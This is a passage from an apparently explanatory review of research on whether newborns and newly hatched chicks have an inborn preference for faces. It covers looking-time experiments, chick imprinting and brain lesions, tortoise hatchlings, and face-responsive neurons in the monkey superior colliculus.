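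Umilta, Simion and Valenza (1996), in *Newborn's Preference for Faces*, tested whether visibility matters more to newborns than a facelike arrangement. They used white head shapes containing three square blobs, either plain black or striped, with stripes close to the width that newborns see best. When both patterns had the blobs in the upside-down arrangement, 11 babies looked at the striped blobs for 54 seconds and at the plain ones for 23. The researchers then gave 15 other babies a choice between plain blobs arranged as a face and striped blobs arranged upside down. These babies looked at the face for 80 seconds and at the striped pattern for 49, the opposite of what would be expected if visibility mattered more.

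This is good evidence that arrangement can outweigh visibility, at least when the difference in visibility is of this size. It is not evidence that the arrangement has to be that of a face, because the preferred pattern was also more top-heavy, with two blobs above one instead of one above two. Kleiner's result has the same weakness, since the face newborns preferred was much more top-heavy than the hybrid.

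### More elements at the top

Simion and colleagues found that babies between one and four days old prefer top-heavy patterns, even ones that look nothing like faces. They arranged five black squares inside a square frame, for example in the shape of a T or an arch. Whatever the shape, the babies preferred the version with more squares in the upper half.

Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns’ Preference for Faces*, then ran three experiments using patterns of three black squares in a white head shape, which were much closer to Conspec's supposed template. Each experiment tested 15 or 16 babies aged about one to three and a half days. In the first, both patterns were lopsided, so neither was arranged like a face. The babies looked at the pattern with two squares at the top for 54 seconds and at the one with two at the bottom for 38 seconds.

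The second experiment paired a three-square face with the lopsided pattern that had two squares at the top. On the toy grid, the template scores the face 3 and any lopsided pattern of this kind at most 1.5, while the top-heavy rule scores both patterns 1. The babies looked at the face for 41 seconds and at the other pattern for 35, a difference that was not significant. This fits the top-heavy rule, which predicts no preference, but an experiment with 15 babies could easily miss a modest preference for the face.

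The third experiment set the two rules directly against each other. One pattern had the squares arranged as a face but crowded into the lower half of the head. The other was the same arrangement rotated by 180 degrees, so that it was an upside-down face in the upper half. A rough version on the toy grid looks like this:

| Pattern | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Template | Top minus bottom | Looking time |
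|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face in the lower half | 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 | −1 | 23 seconds |
| Inverted face in the upper half | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 44 seconds |

The template favours the first pattern and the top-heavy rule favours the second. The babies looked at the second for almost twice as long, and 12 of the 15 preferred it. Photographs gave a similar result. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) describes an experiment in which newborns preferred a scrambled photograph of a face to the intact one when the scrambled version had more features at the top.

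These results rule out a face template that outweighs every other influence, but they are compatible with a weaker one. Three blobs squashed into the bottom of a head match a face poorly, so the template may barely respond to them, and a general bias toward top-heavy patterns may then determine what newborns prefer. Turati and colleagues accept that this is possible, as is a template so loose that almost any top-heavy pattern triggers it. They think a general bias is the simpler explanation because it also accounts for the results with the T and the arch.

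Newborns may favour top-heavy patterns because they see better in the upper part of their visual field, perhaps because the superior colliculus has a large role in exploring that region. However, the bias seems to concern the upper part of an object, not of the whole visual field. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) point out in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli* that the bias disappears if the elements lack a high-contrast border around them. Johnson and colleagues add that no experiment had yet measured newborns' eye movements well enough to control which part of the visual field each element fell in.

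Newborns also respond to how well a pattern's outline fits its contents. A head is wider at the top, where it has two eyes, than at the bottom, where it has one mouth. Simion and her co-workers call this match congruency, and they found that newborns prefer it even in triangles and trapezoids. *Congruency as a Nonspecific Perceptual Property Contributing to Newborns’ Face Preference* (Macchi Cassia, Valenza and colleagues, 2008) reports that congruency in patterns unlike faces attracts newborns as strongly as a face-like arrangement does. A baby who prefers top-heavy, congruent patterns will look at many faces, but each added condition makes the supposedly general bias look more like a description of a face.

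### Dark patches on a lighter surface

Researchers had always used dark features on a light head. Farroni and colleagues reversed the contrast, reasoning that real eyes and mouths are recessed and so lie in shadow when light comes from above. A detector for real faces should therefore need dark patches on a lighter surface, whereas a bias towards more elements at the top should work just as well with the contrast reversed.

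Researchers tested 105 babies between 13 hours and 7 days old. With black squares on a white head, the babies looked longer at the upright arrangement than at the inverted one. With white squares on a black head, they showed no significant preference. Replacing the bright background with grey, in case it had distracted them, made no difference. The researchers then put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil in the white of an eye. The preference returned, and the babies looked at the upright arrangement 17 times on average, compared with 12 for the inverted one.

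The results were similar with photographs of a woman's face. In ordinary contrast, 15 of 16 babies looked longer when the features were upright than when they were inverted, but in photographic negative only 9 of 15 did. In a final experiment, babies looked longer at a face lit from above than the same face lit from below.

Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the failure to find a preference in the reversed patterns is inconclusive. Reversing the contrast shifts every phase by 180 degrees and could make the pattern harder to recognize, since people tend to see black regions as objects and white ones as background. This is a fair objection to the first result, but it explains less well why the preference returned when small black squares were added inside the white ones, since the head was still black and the added squares made the pattern darker overall.

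In the toy grid, reversing the contrast does not distinguish the template from every form of top-heavy bias. If the top-heavy rule counts only dark cells, the upright face then scores −1 and the inverted face 1. The template also scores the inverted face higher, at 1.5 compared with −3 for the upright face. Both rules predict that babies will switch to the inverted pattern. Babies looked at it slightly longer in both experiments with white squares, but the difference was not significant. The result counts only against a rule that ignores whether the elements are dark or light. Johnson and colleagues conclude that two candidates remain: a surface with more dark areas in its upper half, and a surface with dark areas roughly where the eyes and mouth should be.

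Farroni and colleagues also suggest that babies may be looking for eye contact. People judge where someone is looking from the dark iris against the white of the eye, which would explain why the black squares mattered. In another of Farroni's studies, described in Science News, babies two to five days old paid more attention to faces looking straight at them than to faces looking to one side. Farroni and colleagues add that this preference disappears when the faces are upside down, which makes sense if babies are looking for someone to communicate with, since people rarely communicate upside down.

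Simion and Di Giorgio cite two findings that fit badly with this. Newborns did not prefer a human face to a monkey's when researchers matched the two for contrast and fineness of detail, even though human eyes show much more white. They also did not prefer a monkey's face with human eyes pasted in to the same face with its own eyes. Johnson and colleagues think a detector for coarse face-like patterns could explain the preference for direct gaze without any special interest in eyes. A face looking straight ahead has its dark irises in the middle of the eyes, so it may match such a pattern better.

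### Seeing with two eyes

Wilkinson, Rea and colleagues (2012), in *Innate Neonatal Face Preference*, propose that a pair of eyes stands out to babies because babies see with two eyes. Their model strengthens whatever matches between the images from the left and right eyes. Two dark spots side by side can produce an extra match, because one eye can point at the left spot while the other points at the right. Newborns are not yet good at combining the images from their two eyes, so this false match might make a face more conspicuous to them than to an adult.

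The researchers tested the idea on iCub, a humanoid robot with two cameras for eyes, and compared it with a model based on Conspec. Wilkinson, Paikan and colleagues developed the idea further with robotic and computer models in *Staring us in the face?* (2014). According to Simion and Di Giorgio, the version that used both cameras produced preferences like those of newborns without containing any representation of a face. The model may also explain why newborns prefer horizontal stripes to vertical ones, because horizontal stripes look much the same to both eyes.

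Johnson and colleagues object that the model does not satisfactorily explain why babies prefer upright faces to inverted ones. An inverted face also has two dark spots side by side, but lower down.

An experiment published long before the model poses a more serious problem for it. Umilta and colleagues tested 15 newborns one eye at a time, showing a single pattern on one side or the other. When the pattern was on the outer side of the open eye, the babies turned to the three-blob face an average of 2.13 times and to the inverted version 1.47 times. Matching between the two eyes cannot cause a preference in a baby who is using only one. It might still strengthen the preference when both eyes are open, but the preference does not seem to depend on it.

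### A fuller picture of a face, inherited or learned

Quinn and Slater think that newborns' idea of a face is much richer than three blobs. Their evidence includes newborns' preference for faces that adults find attractive, which is hard to explain if newborns look only for three blobs. In *Newborn Infants' Preference for Attractive Faces*, Slater, Bremner and colleagues (2000) investigated which parts of the face are responsible for this preference. They showed photographs of women's faces to babies who were on average 57 hours old. They had digitally swapped the eyes, nose and mouth between attractive and unattractive faces, leaving the hair and outline in place.

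When the two faces in a pair had the same outline but different features, the babies spent 57 per cent of their looking time on the more attractive one. Of the 16 babies, 12 preferred the attractive faces and 2 the unattractive ones. When the faces had the same features but different outlines, the babies divided their time almost equally (51 per cent to 49).

The paper's test of the difference between these two conditions contains a mistake. The published chi-square of 7.14 compares one group's 12-to-2 split with an even split and leaves out the other group, which split 6 to 7. Comparing the two groups gives a chi-square of about 4.7 (p of about .03), so the evidence that features matter more than outline is weaker than it appears.

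If newborns do notice attractiveness, their preference may be learned rather than inborn. Adults judge a computer-made average of many faces to be attractive, so a baby might prefer attractive faces because they are closer to a rough average it has formed of the faces it has seen. Slater and colleagues leave open whether the baby's standard is inborn or comes from a few days of seeing people. Babies can apparently form such averages quickly. In *Newborns Form “Prototypes” in Less Than 1 Minute*, newborns preferred a blend of faces they had just seen to a blend of unfamiliar faces.

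In most of these experiments the babies had already spent a day or more among people, and Turati and colleagues admit that their results do not show whether the preferences are innate. Babies might like top-heavy patterns because they have learned to like faces, rather than the other way round.

In *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from inborn bias by pairing adult faces with newborn faces, which babies in a maternity ward see much less often. The participants were White babies two to five days old, recruited in France between 2012 and 2015.

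| Faces shown | Babies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upright White faces | 21 | Preferred the adult (d = 0.95) |
| Upright Chinese faces | 22 | No preference |
| Inverted White faces | 23 | No preference |

The preference in the first group was large. It did not appear with the Chinese faces, whose eyes and mouths are in the same places, so a preference for three blobs, top-heaviness or conspicuous eyes is unlikely to explain it. It also disappeared when the photographs were turned upside down, so a simpler difference between them, such as contrast, is an unlikely cause. Damon and colleagues conclude that the babies preferred the kind of face that had become familiar. *An adult face bias in infants that is modulated by face race* reports the same pattern in White babies aged three and a half and six months.

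The conclusion is somewhat uncertain. A significant preference in one group and none in the others does not by itself show that the groups differ, and each group had fewer than 25 babies. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces (2005)*, which found that newborns had no preference between faces of their own and another ethnic group. If a few days is enough to learn what White adults look like, one might expect babies to prefer a White adult to a Chinese one. One guess is that the learning shows only when the adult's face is contrasted with an unfamiliar newborn's.

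Even if Damon and colleagues are right, they have shown only that learning affects which of two faces a baby prefers by its second day or soon after. Both faces would set off a three-blob detector, so the experiment could not show whether the babies had one. To test for an inborn preference for faces over other things, researchers need babies who have hardly seen a face.

In *Is there an innate face detection module in the human newborn?*, Wilkinson (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found only five that tested babies within an hour of birth. In those five, babies showed a robust preference for one face-like pattern but not for another. In most of the other 17, babies two to seven days old showed moderate to large preferences for a variety of patterns. Wilkinson argues that psychologists have dismissed learning too readily and have miscited the original study so often that the evidence looks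 far more consistent than it is. If Wilkinson is right, there is little reason to believe in a dedicated face detector.

Learning could explain why preferences are broader and more reliable after two days than after one hour, although older babies are also easier to test. But it explains the results from the youngest babies less well. In the tracking experiments, the preference did not grow with age. Macmillan's *Newborns’ preference for faces* also mentions a Canadian study by Mondloch and colleagues in which babies with an average age of 53 minutes preferred a three-blob face to the same blobs inverted. A few glimpses of a midwife could conceivably have taught them this, but they would have had to generalise at once from a moving, coloured face to three black squares.

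Ronga, Poles and colleagues report in *At First Sight* that, from 26 weeks of gestation, fetuses' eye movements also show a preference for three dots arranged like a face. Like the disputed study by Reid and colleagues, this one leaves open whether the dots are still separate when they reach the fetus.

The evidence best fits a weak inborn bias towards dark patches in the upper part of a lighter, bounded shape, which babies begin to supplement within days of birth with what they learn about particular faces. It is still unclear whether the bias also requires a dark patch where the mouth should be.

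### What a crude detector would find around a newborn

Farroni and colleagues argue that a face detector should be judged by how reliably it draws a baby's attention to faces in ordinary surroundings, not by how closely its pattern resembles a face. By that standard, a top-heavy bias would count as a face detector if few other things near a baby set it off. The textbook publisher Macmillan goes further, saying that this bias is all a newborn needs to look longer at its mother's face than at anything else.

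A parent leaning over a cot is close to an ideal target for a newborn's face detector. The face is large, upright and near enough for the eyes and mouth to show as dark patches, and a ceiling light or a window usually puts the eye sockets in shadow. The detector would respond equally well to a stranger, a portrait or a monkey. It would also respond to a teddy bear with button eyes, and to an American power socket close enough to look as large as a face.

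The toy template would miss many real faces. A face three metres away appears only a tenth as wide as it does at 30 centimetres. A face in profile shows only one eye, and light from a lamp on the floor can remove the shadows around the eyes. If a mother lies at right angles to her baby, her face is sideways from the baby's point of view and scores 0 on the template. Caregivers largely prevent this last problem, because they tend to line up their heads with the baby's before they start to interact.

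According to Simion and Di Giorgio, by three months babies prefer an intact face to a scrambled one, even when the scrambled face has more features at the top. By then they also prefer human faces to monkey faces.

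## Chicks that prefer a hen before they have seen one

Even a baby tested nine minutes after birth may have glimpsed a midwife's face, and keeping newborns in the dark to rule this out would be unethical. Researchers can do this with chicks by incubating the eggs in darkness. A chick can see well and walk soon after it hatches, so the first object it sees can be the one in the experiment. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face processing in animal models* that growing up in the dark does not harm a chick's visual system, although it does harm the visual systems of many mammals.

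In filial imprinting, a young bird learns to recognise a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching, and then follows it. Lemche (2020), in *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress*, credits the first report to Douglas Spalding in the nineteenth century, long before Konrad Lorenz. According to Johnson and colleagues, a day-old chick in a laboratory will imprint on almost any moving object larger than a matchbox. After a few hours with a red box or a blue ball, it prefers that object to anything new. But in the wild, chicks reliably imprint on their mothers, so something must steer them towards hens.

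### A hen in pieces

In 1985, Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn exposed some chicks to a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, and others to a red box. A day later, both groups preferred to approach the fowl. Chicks that had seen neither object and had only been able to run about also preferred the fowl.

Chicks develop their preference for a hen after hatching. Morton and Johnson report that it develops only if the chick can move around at some point between 12 and 36 hours after hatching, perhaps because activity raises its testosterone. Handling the chick or playing it a hen's calls can also bring out the preference within a few hours. None of these experiences shows the chick what a hen looks like, so the preference is innate in Morton and Johnson's sense.

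Johnson and Horn then investigated which parts of the hen mattered by cutting some up. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, summarise the results of these 1988 experiments, all on chicks reared in the dark:

| Comparison with an intact stuffed hen | Result |
|---|---|
| A plain or striped red box | Chicks preferred the hen |
| Small pieces of hen's pelt pasted on a box in random order | Chicks preferred the hen |
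| A hen with its body parts reassembled in the wrong places but its head visible | No preference |
| A hen's head alone, mounted on a box | As attractive as the whole hen |
| A stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat | No preference |

The box covered in pelt had the same colours and texture as the hen, so colour and texture cannot explain the preference. Chicks were still attracted to a hen with its wings and legs in the wrong places, and to a head with no body. They seem to have responded to the arrangement of features on the head and neck. The head did not have to be a hen's or even a bird's, since a polecat also attracted them, although polecats eat chicks. This detector can distinguish a mother from the bushes and stones around a nest, but the chick has to learn to tell her from other animals.

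### Separating the preference from the learning

The learning depends on a small region of the chick's forebrain called the intermediate medial mesopallium, or IMM. If researchers destroy it on both sides of the brain, before or after a chick spends time with an object, the chick later shows little preference for that object. Lesions of similar size elsewhere in the forebrain have no significant effect on imprinting. Chicks without an IMM can still learn which of two pedals to press for a reward, so the damage does not prevent all learning. But they can no longer learn to recognise a food they dislike, so the region is involved in more than learning about companions.

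Horn and McCabe noticed in 1984 that the damage depended on what the chick had imprinted on. Two other kinds of evidence, from a drug and a hormone, produced a similar split:

| Evidence | Chicks trained on a red box | Chicks trained on a stuffed hen |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions to the IMM | Preference badly impaired | Preference mildly impaired |
| DSP4, a toxin that depletes noradrenaline in the forebrain | Preference badly impaired | Preference mildly impaired |
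| Testosterone level | No correlation with preference | Correlated with preference |

Horn, Johnson and their colleagues explained this by proposing two systems. A chick trained on a box prefers the box only because of what it has learned, so losing the IMM removes the preference. A chick trained on a hen also has an inborn tendency to approach hens, which survives the lesion. Johnson and Horn confirmed that IMM lesions leave the untrained preference for a hen intact.

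The theory also predicts that a chick without an IMM should be attracted to hens in general but unable to recognise its own. Johnson and Horn tested this in 1987 by exposing chicks to one stuffed hen and later letting them choose between it and another. Intact chicks and chicks with lesions elsewhere in the forebrain preferred the familiar hen, but chicks with IMM lesions did not. The loss seems to last. In a later experiment, normal three-month-old females preferred an unfamiliar male of their own strain to the male they had grown up with, while females that had lost the IMM on their first day of life showed no preference among the males.

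The case for two systems would be stronger if researchers had found a lesion that removes the inborn preference and spares learning. Rosa Salva and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no lesion had yet affected the preference. Johnson and colleagues think it probably depends on the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, but the only support from lesion studies is that damage to the other regions tested did not affect it. Without such a lesion, one could argue that a single system produces both preferences, and that the liking for hens is harder to destroy because it is stronger than the liking for boxes. The testosterone result fits that idea less well, because a single system would not obviously explain why the hormone is associated with one preference and not the other.

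Sgadò and colleagues describe experiments in which exposure to valproic acid, an anticonvulsant that interferes with brain development, impaired chicks' inborn preferences for a stuffed hen and for face-like patterns. Because the drug affects so much of the brain, these experiments cannot show where the detector is. But if such chicks can still imprint normally, rearing them with a real hen would show how much the detector contributes to attachment. If they still became attached to her, the detector would be useful as a safeguard but not necessary for attachment.

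### Filtering what the chick learns, or turning it towards the hen

The evidence from babies did not settle whether an inborn detector filters what reaches the learning system or only turns the animal towards what it should learn about. If the detector were a filter, a chick that had developed its preference for hens should be unable to learn about a red box. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn tested this in 1989 and found that such chicks could still learn about artificial objects. This rules out a filter that blocks everything unlike a hen, but not one that only weakens other signals.

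It is harder to rule out that the detector sends a "learn now" signal to the learning system. One apparent sign of such a signal is that chicks' preference for a hen is more stable than their preference for a box. A chick that imprints on a box and then spends time with a hen will switch to the hen, but a chick that meets the hen first will not switch to the box. This might mean that chicks learn about hens more thoroughly, but Morton and Johnson explain it without any difference in learning. They suppose that the inborn and learned attractions add up.

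As an invented example, suppose a hen starts with an attraction of 2 and a box with 0, and time spent with either one adds 3 to its attraction. A chick that has met only the box prefers it by 3 to 2. After it meets the hen, it prefers the hen by 5 to 3. A chick that meets the hen first prefers her by 5 to 0, and meeting the box only narrows this to 5 to 3. The chick ends up preferring the hen in either order, although it learned the same amount about each.

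Johnson and colleagues therefore favour the view that the detector only turns the chick towards the hen. A chick normally hatches close to its mother, so a tendency to approach her would give the learning system enough information about her. This is the simplest account that fits the behaviour, but a brain experiment complicates it slightly. In *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019) mention their earlier finding that the IMM of inexperienced chicks responded differently to sights with the shape or movement of a real bird. The detector might be sending the IMM a signal, or the chicks might simply have paid more attention to the more bird-like sight. Making chicks look at a hen and a box for equal time would help to distinguish these explanations.

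### Working to see an object

A baby that follows a drawing with its eyes does little to keep the drawing in view, and the experimenter soon takes it away. An imprinted chick gets up and follows the particular hen it has learned about. Its attraction to heads in general thus becomes an attachment to one individual, which no inborn detector could have specified.

Chicks will also learn a new action when the reward is seeing an object. In 1988, Bolhuis and Johnson trained chicks to press a pedal that gave them a view of an illuminated red box, and the chicks imprinted on the box as they did so. Each chick had a partner that saw the box at the same times but had no control over it. The partners came to prefer the box just as strongly, so chicks did not need to control the view in order to imprint.

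The reward in these experiments was a box, so they do not show that a hen-like shape is itself a primary reward. The box was rewarding even without imprinting. Bateson and Reese found in 1968 that chicks already imprinted on a rotating, lit-up box learned to press a pedal for it no faster than chicks that were not. Morton and Johnson infer that the system that learns to press pedals cannot use what imprinting has stored. The box may instead have been so attractive to young chicks already that imprinting on it could not speed up learning further. To test whether the detector alone can make a sight rewarding, an experiment could have inexperienced chicks work to see either a hen's head or a scrambled one.

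Mayer and colleagues put nine inexperienced chicks, one at a time, in a running wheel between a rotating stuffed hen and a rotating box covered with scrambled pieces of hen. The chicks turned the wheel an average of 84 times in half an hour, although running brought them no nearer to either object. All nine ran more towards the hen than towards the box, and on average 64 per cent of their running was towards the hen. This effort is some evidence that they found the hen rewarding, but it is weaker evidence than a newly learned action would be, because chicks naturally run towards things.

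### The same faces for chicks and babies

Rosa Salva and colleagues gave chicks and human newborns a choice between a colour photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled image with the same colours and the same amounts of coarse and fine detail. The 40 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in lit cages lined with white paper, where their water showed no visible reflections. Whenever the experimenters handled a chick, they covered its head or eyes. On its second day, each chick spent six minutes in a 45-centimetre runway with the face at one end and the scrambled image at the other. The 13 babies, aged one to five days, saw the two images side by side.

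| Measure | Chicks | Babies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns of the head or gaze that were towards the face | 59% | 61% |
| Share of time spent near the face (chicks) or looking at it (babies) | 71% | 78% |

All four figures were significantly above 50 per cent, and 29 of the 40 chicks went to the face first. The chicks had never seen a face, so they could not have learned to prefer one. This result reduces the need to explain the babies' preference by rapid learning, but it does not rule that explanation out, because two species can arrive at the same behaviour in different ways.

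The scrambled image controlled for colour and detail, but only the face looked like a single, symmetrical object with a clear outline. All the chicks also saw the same pair of images, so something peculiar to that photograph might have attracted them. Rosa Salva and colleagues answer the first objection with their earlier experiments on simplified drawings, in which chicks preferred a face-like pattern to other symmetrical patterns with an equally clear structure, whether the upper or lower half had more features.

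The result with the drawings shows that a bias towards top-heavy patterns does not account for chicks' behaviour, though it may account for much of what human newborns do. As in newborns, reversing the light and dark areas of a pattern affects chicks' preference.

### Responses inside the brain

Mayer and colleagues looked for the brain regions involved by showing eight inexperienced chicks the stuffed hen and another eight the scrambled one. They counted neurons containing c-Fos, a protein that many neurons make after being active. In the nucleus taeniae, which corresponds to part of the mammalian amygdala, the density of these neurons averaged 877 in the chicks that saw the hen and 529 in the others (p = .025). Five other areas showed no significant difference. The finding needs repeating because the study tested six areas in so few chicks. It also cannot show whether the nucleus taeniae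 detects the hen itself or receives signals from another area that does.

In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) instead recorded from single neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, a forebrain region that combines information from several senses and that researchers often compare to the mammalian prefrontal cortex. The chicks were about a week old and had never seen a face. The experimenter wore a black mask, and the cages were made of non-reflective material.

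Each chick watched a screen showing an empty head outline, in which dark shapes appeared for half a second at a time. In the face-like pattern, two eyes sat above a beak. The six comparison patterns were the same three shapes upside down, three shapes in a row, both eyes alone, the left eye alone, the right eye alone and the beak alone. Kobylkov and colleagues called a neuron face-selective only if its response to the face differed from its response to each of the other patterns for at least a tenth of a second.

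Of the 540 neurons, 43 (8 per cent) met this standard. When the researchers randomly shuffled the records of which pattern had appeared when, about 20 met it by chance. But 39 neurons were selective for the beak alone, and 33 each for the upside-down face and the row, so the count alone is weak evidence that the upright face is special. The stronger evidence is that the face-selective neurons passed the test by a wider margin than the chance ones did, which was not true of the neurons selective for other patterns.

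Kobylkov and colleagues also trained a computer program to identify, from the activity of a chick's neurons, which of 11 patterns the chick was seeing. Using only the face-selective neurons, the program identified the upright face 42 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. This result is somewhat inflated because the researchers had picked those neurons for their response to that face. In a fairer test using all 540 neurons, the program still identified the face 24 per cent of the time. Without the 43 face-selective neurons, it could not distinguish the upright face from the inverted one.

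Most of the face-selective neurons responded less strongly when the eyes were shifted to one side. The 39 neurons that became more active for the face showed no significant difference between a blurred face and one containing only fine detail, although a detector for coarse patterns should respond more strongly to the blurred one. The study did not use photographs or ordinary objects, so it is unclear how these neurons would respond to a real hen.

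These neurons may not be the detector. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) suggest that the neurons could be relaying the result of earlier processing below the forebrain, perhaps in the amygdala. They point out that the program could recognise the face very soon after it appeared, about 30 milliseconds by the published analysis. That analysis smoothed the neurons' activity over a much longer period, so the true delay could be greater. Nobody has yet shown that these neurons make a chick approach a face, but their activity shows that a brain can distinguish a face-like arrangement from its parts without prior experience of faces.

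### Walking dots and solitary tortoises

Chicks also have inborn preferences for movement. Researchers test these with point-light displays, animations in which a few dots mark the joints of an otherwise invisible animal. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, found that chicks hatched in the dark approach dots that move like a walking hen or like a cat. As with the stuffed polecat, the chicks seem to pick out animals in general.

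Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, tested whether chicks also respond to the relation between two animals. They gave 240 inexperienced chicks a choice between two dot hens walking face to face and two walking back to back. Only 52 per cent of the chicks' first choices were for the facing pair. Over half an hour, females spent slightly more time near the facing pair (d = 0.2, p = .03), and males showed no preference. The researchers argue that because only females, the more sociable sex in chickens, showed a preference, it must concern the social meaning of the display. That does not follow, because females could also be more sensitive to a simpler cue. For example, chicks tend to line up with the direction dot animals walk, so hens walking towards each other would lead a chick inwards.

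Morandi-Raikova, Zanon and Vallortigara (2026), in *The naive brain detects face-to-face biological motion*, followed this up in 18 females by measuring activity of the gene that produces c-Fos. In the right caudolateral nidopallium, activity was higher in chicks that saw the facing pair, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .051). The amygdala and the septum, another region involved in social behaviour, showed no difference. Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026), in *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, found that the cortex of human infants responded more strongly to facing pairs at 6 and 10 months, though by then the infants had watched people interact many times. If the chicks' preference is real, it needs some mechanism besides a face detector, since a face detector can't register which way two animals are walking relative to each other. The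 evidence for this preference is so far much weaker than the evidence that chicks prefer a hen's head.

Chicks and babies both depend on a parent, which suggests that face detectors evolved to keep the young close to their caregivers. Versace, Damini and Stancher (2020), in *Early preference for face-like stimuli in solitary species*, tested this idea on hatchlings of five species of tortoise. Hatchlings with no visual experience preferred to approach a face-like arrangement of three blobs over other arrangements. The idea predicts no such preference, because tortoises live alone and do not care for their young.

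Versace and colleagues suggest that the preference is ancient and did not first evolve because of parental care. Queen Mary University of London's *Tortoise hatchlings are attracted to faces from birth* proposes that a young tortoise could learn from other animals where to find food and other resources. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether hatchlings benefit from approaching other animals, some of which might be predators.

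The detector could still serve parental care in chickens and humans, because evolution often puts an old mechanism to a new use. But the tortoises, the polecat and the cat made of dots suggest that "Conspec" is a misleading name, since the inborn information seems to describe animals in general. A chick becomes attached to its own species because the nearest animal is usually its mother.

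## Face-preferring neurons in the midbrain, and the dispute over their inputs

Morton and Johnson proposed that Conspec lies mainly beneath the cortex. According to the review *Fast Detector/First Responder*, the reason is that a newborn's visual cortex is immature, so older structures such as the superior colliculus probably control where the baby looks. The colliculus would send signals through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, to the amygdala, which responds to emotional expressions among other things. Researchers call this chain the subcortical route.

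Most visual signals go another way. They travel from the eye to a different part of the thalamus, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), then to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, and eventually to the areas of temporal cortex where adults recognise faces. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, estimate that the LGN receives signals from about 90 per cent of the cells that carry information out of a primate's eye. Only 5 to 10 per cent connect directly to the colliculus, whereas in mice the vast majority do. But V1 also sends signals down to the colliculus, so a picture could reach it by either of two paths:

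- eye → colliculus
- eye → LGN → V1 → colliculus

The anatomical claim is therefore that the colliculus contains a fast, coarse face detector, that the detector's input bypasses the cortex, and that the detector works at birth. Each part needs separate evidence because the colliculus might, for example, detect faces using signals from V1, or detect them in adults but not in newborns.

### Older recordings, and people with damaged visual cortex

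In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 neurons near the surface of the colliculus in two adult macaques. Of these, 216 responded to pictures. The pictures included photographs of people, drawn faces, pairs of eyes, simple shapes such as a star, and the pattern that newborns follow, three dark blobs on a bright oval. The neurons responded soonest to the three blobs, and blurring the pictures made no difference, as expected of a coarse detector.

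By the published measurements, the three-blob patterns were also at least four times as bright as any photograph or drawn face, and collicular neurons respond more strongly to brighter things. Brightness cannot be the whole explanation, because the pairs of eyes and the plain square were slightly brighter than the three-blob patterns. Nguyen and colleagues found that the neurons, taken together, distinguished the three-blob patterns within 25 milliseconds, which is puzzling because in later recordings by Katz and colleagues the colliculus did not begin to respond until about 30 milliseconds after pictures appeared.

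The same laboratory found neurons in the pulvinar that responded more strongly to faces and face-like patterns than to simple shapes. But Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that the neurons in both structures responded no differently to upright and inverted face-like patterns, so it may be premature to call them face detectors. Newborns often prefer the upright pattern, and neurons that respond equally to both cannot explain that preference.

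Le and colleagues (2020) examined this more closely in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, using line drawings matched for brightness. Each drawing had an outline, such as a circle or a star, containing an upright face, an inverted face, jumbled features or nothing. Averaged across 146 collicular neurons, responses were stronger to faces than to jumbled features, but about equal for upright and inverted faces. The neurons also responded more strongly to faces when the researchers swapped black and white, a change that abolishes newborns' preference for faces.

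Le and colleagues also analysed the combined activity of 32 neurons that respond to things at the centre of gaze. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a drawing appeared, this activity did separate all the upright faces from all the inverted ones, so the colliculus has some information about which way up a face is. However, only eight of the 40 drawings were upright faces, and the published method does not mention testing the analysis on new drawings. Neurons that respond to things at the edge of the visual field, where Morton and Johnson think Conspec operates, showed no such selectivity for faces in the first 100 milliseconds. They only distinguished drawings with features from empty outlines.

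The monkeys in both experiments had also been trained to press a button when a picture differed from the one before. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, they needed about 11 months of training to do this reliably. The monkeys' neurons may have responded to face-like patterns partly because the animals had spent so long studying them.

Other evidence comes from people with damage to V1. Some of them have blindsight, meaning they can respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Le and colleagues cite a patient who could distinguish normal faces from faces with misplaced features in this way. Ajina, Pollard and Bridge (2020), in *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight*, attribute such patients' ability to evaluate faces to these two subcortical structures. These cases suggest that some information about faces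 can bypass V1 when it is damaged, but they do not establish that it does so in a healthy brain.

### Faces in the corner of a macaque's eye

The strongest evidence that the colliculus prefers faces comes from *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024). The researchers showed two macaques 150 greyscale photographs, 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. Half the faces were human and half were monkey. The researchers matched the five categories for brightness, contrast, size and the amount of coarse and fine detail, so that neurons could not appear to prefer faces just because the faces were easier to see. Each monkey kept its eyes on a central spot while pictures appeared for 0.4 seconds at a time, typically about 8 degrees to the side.

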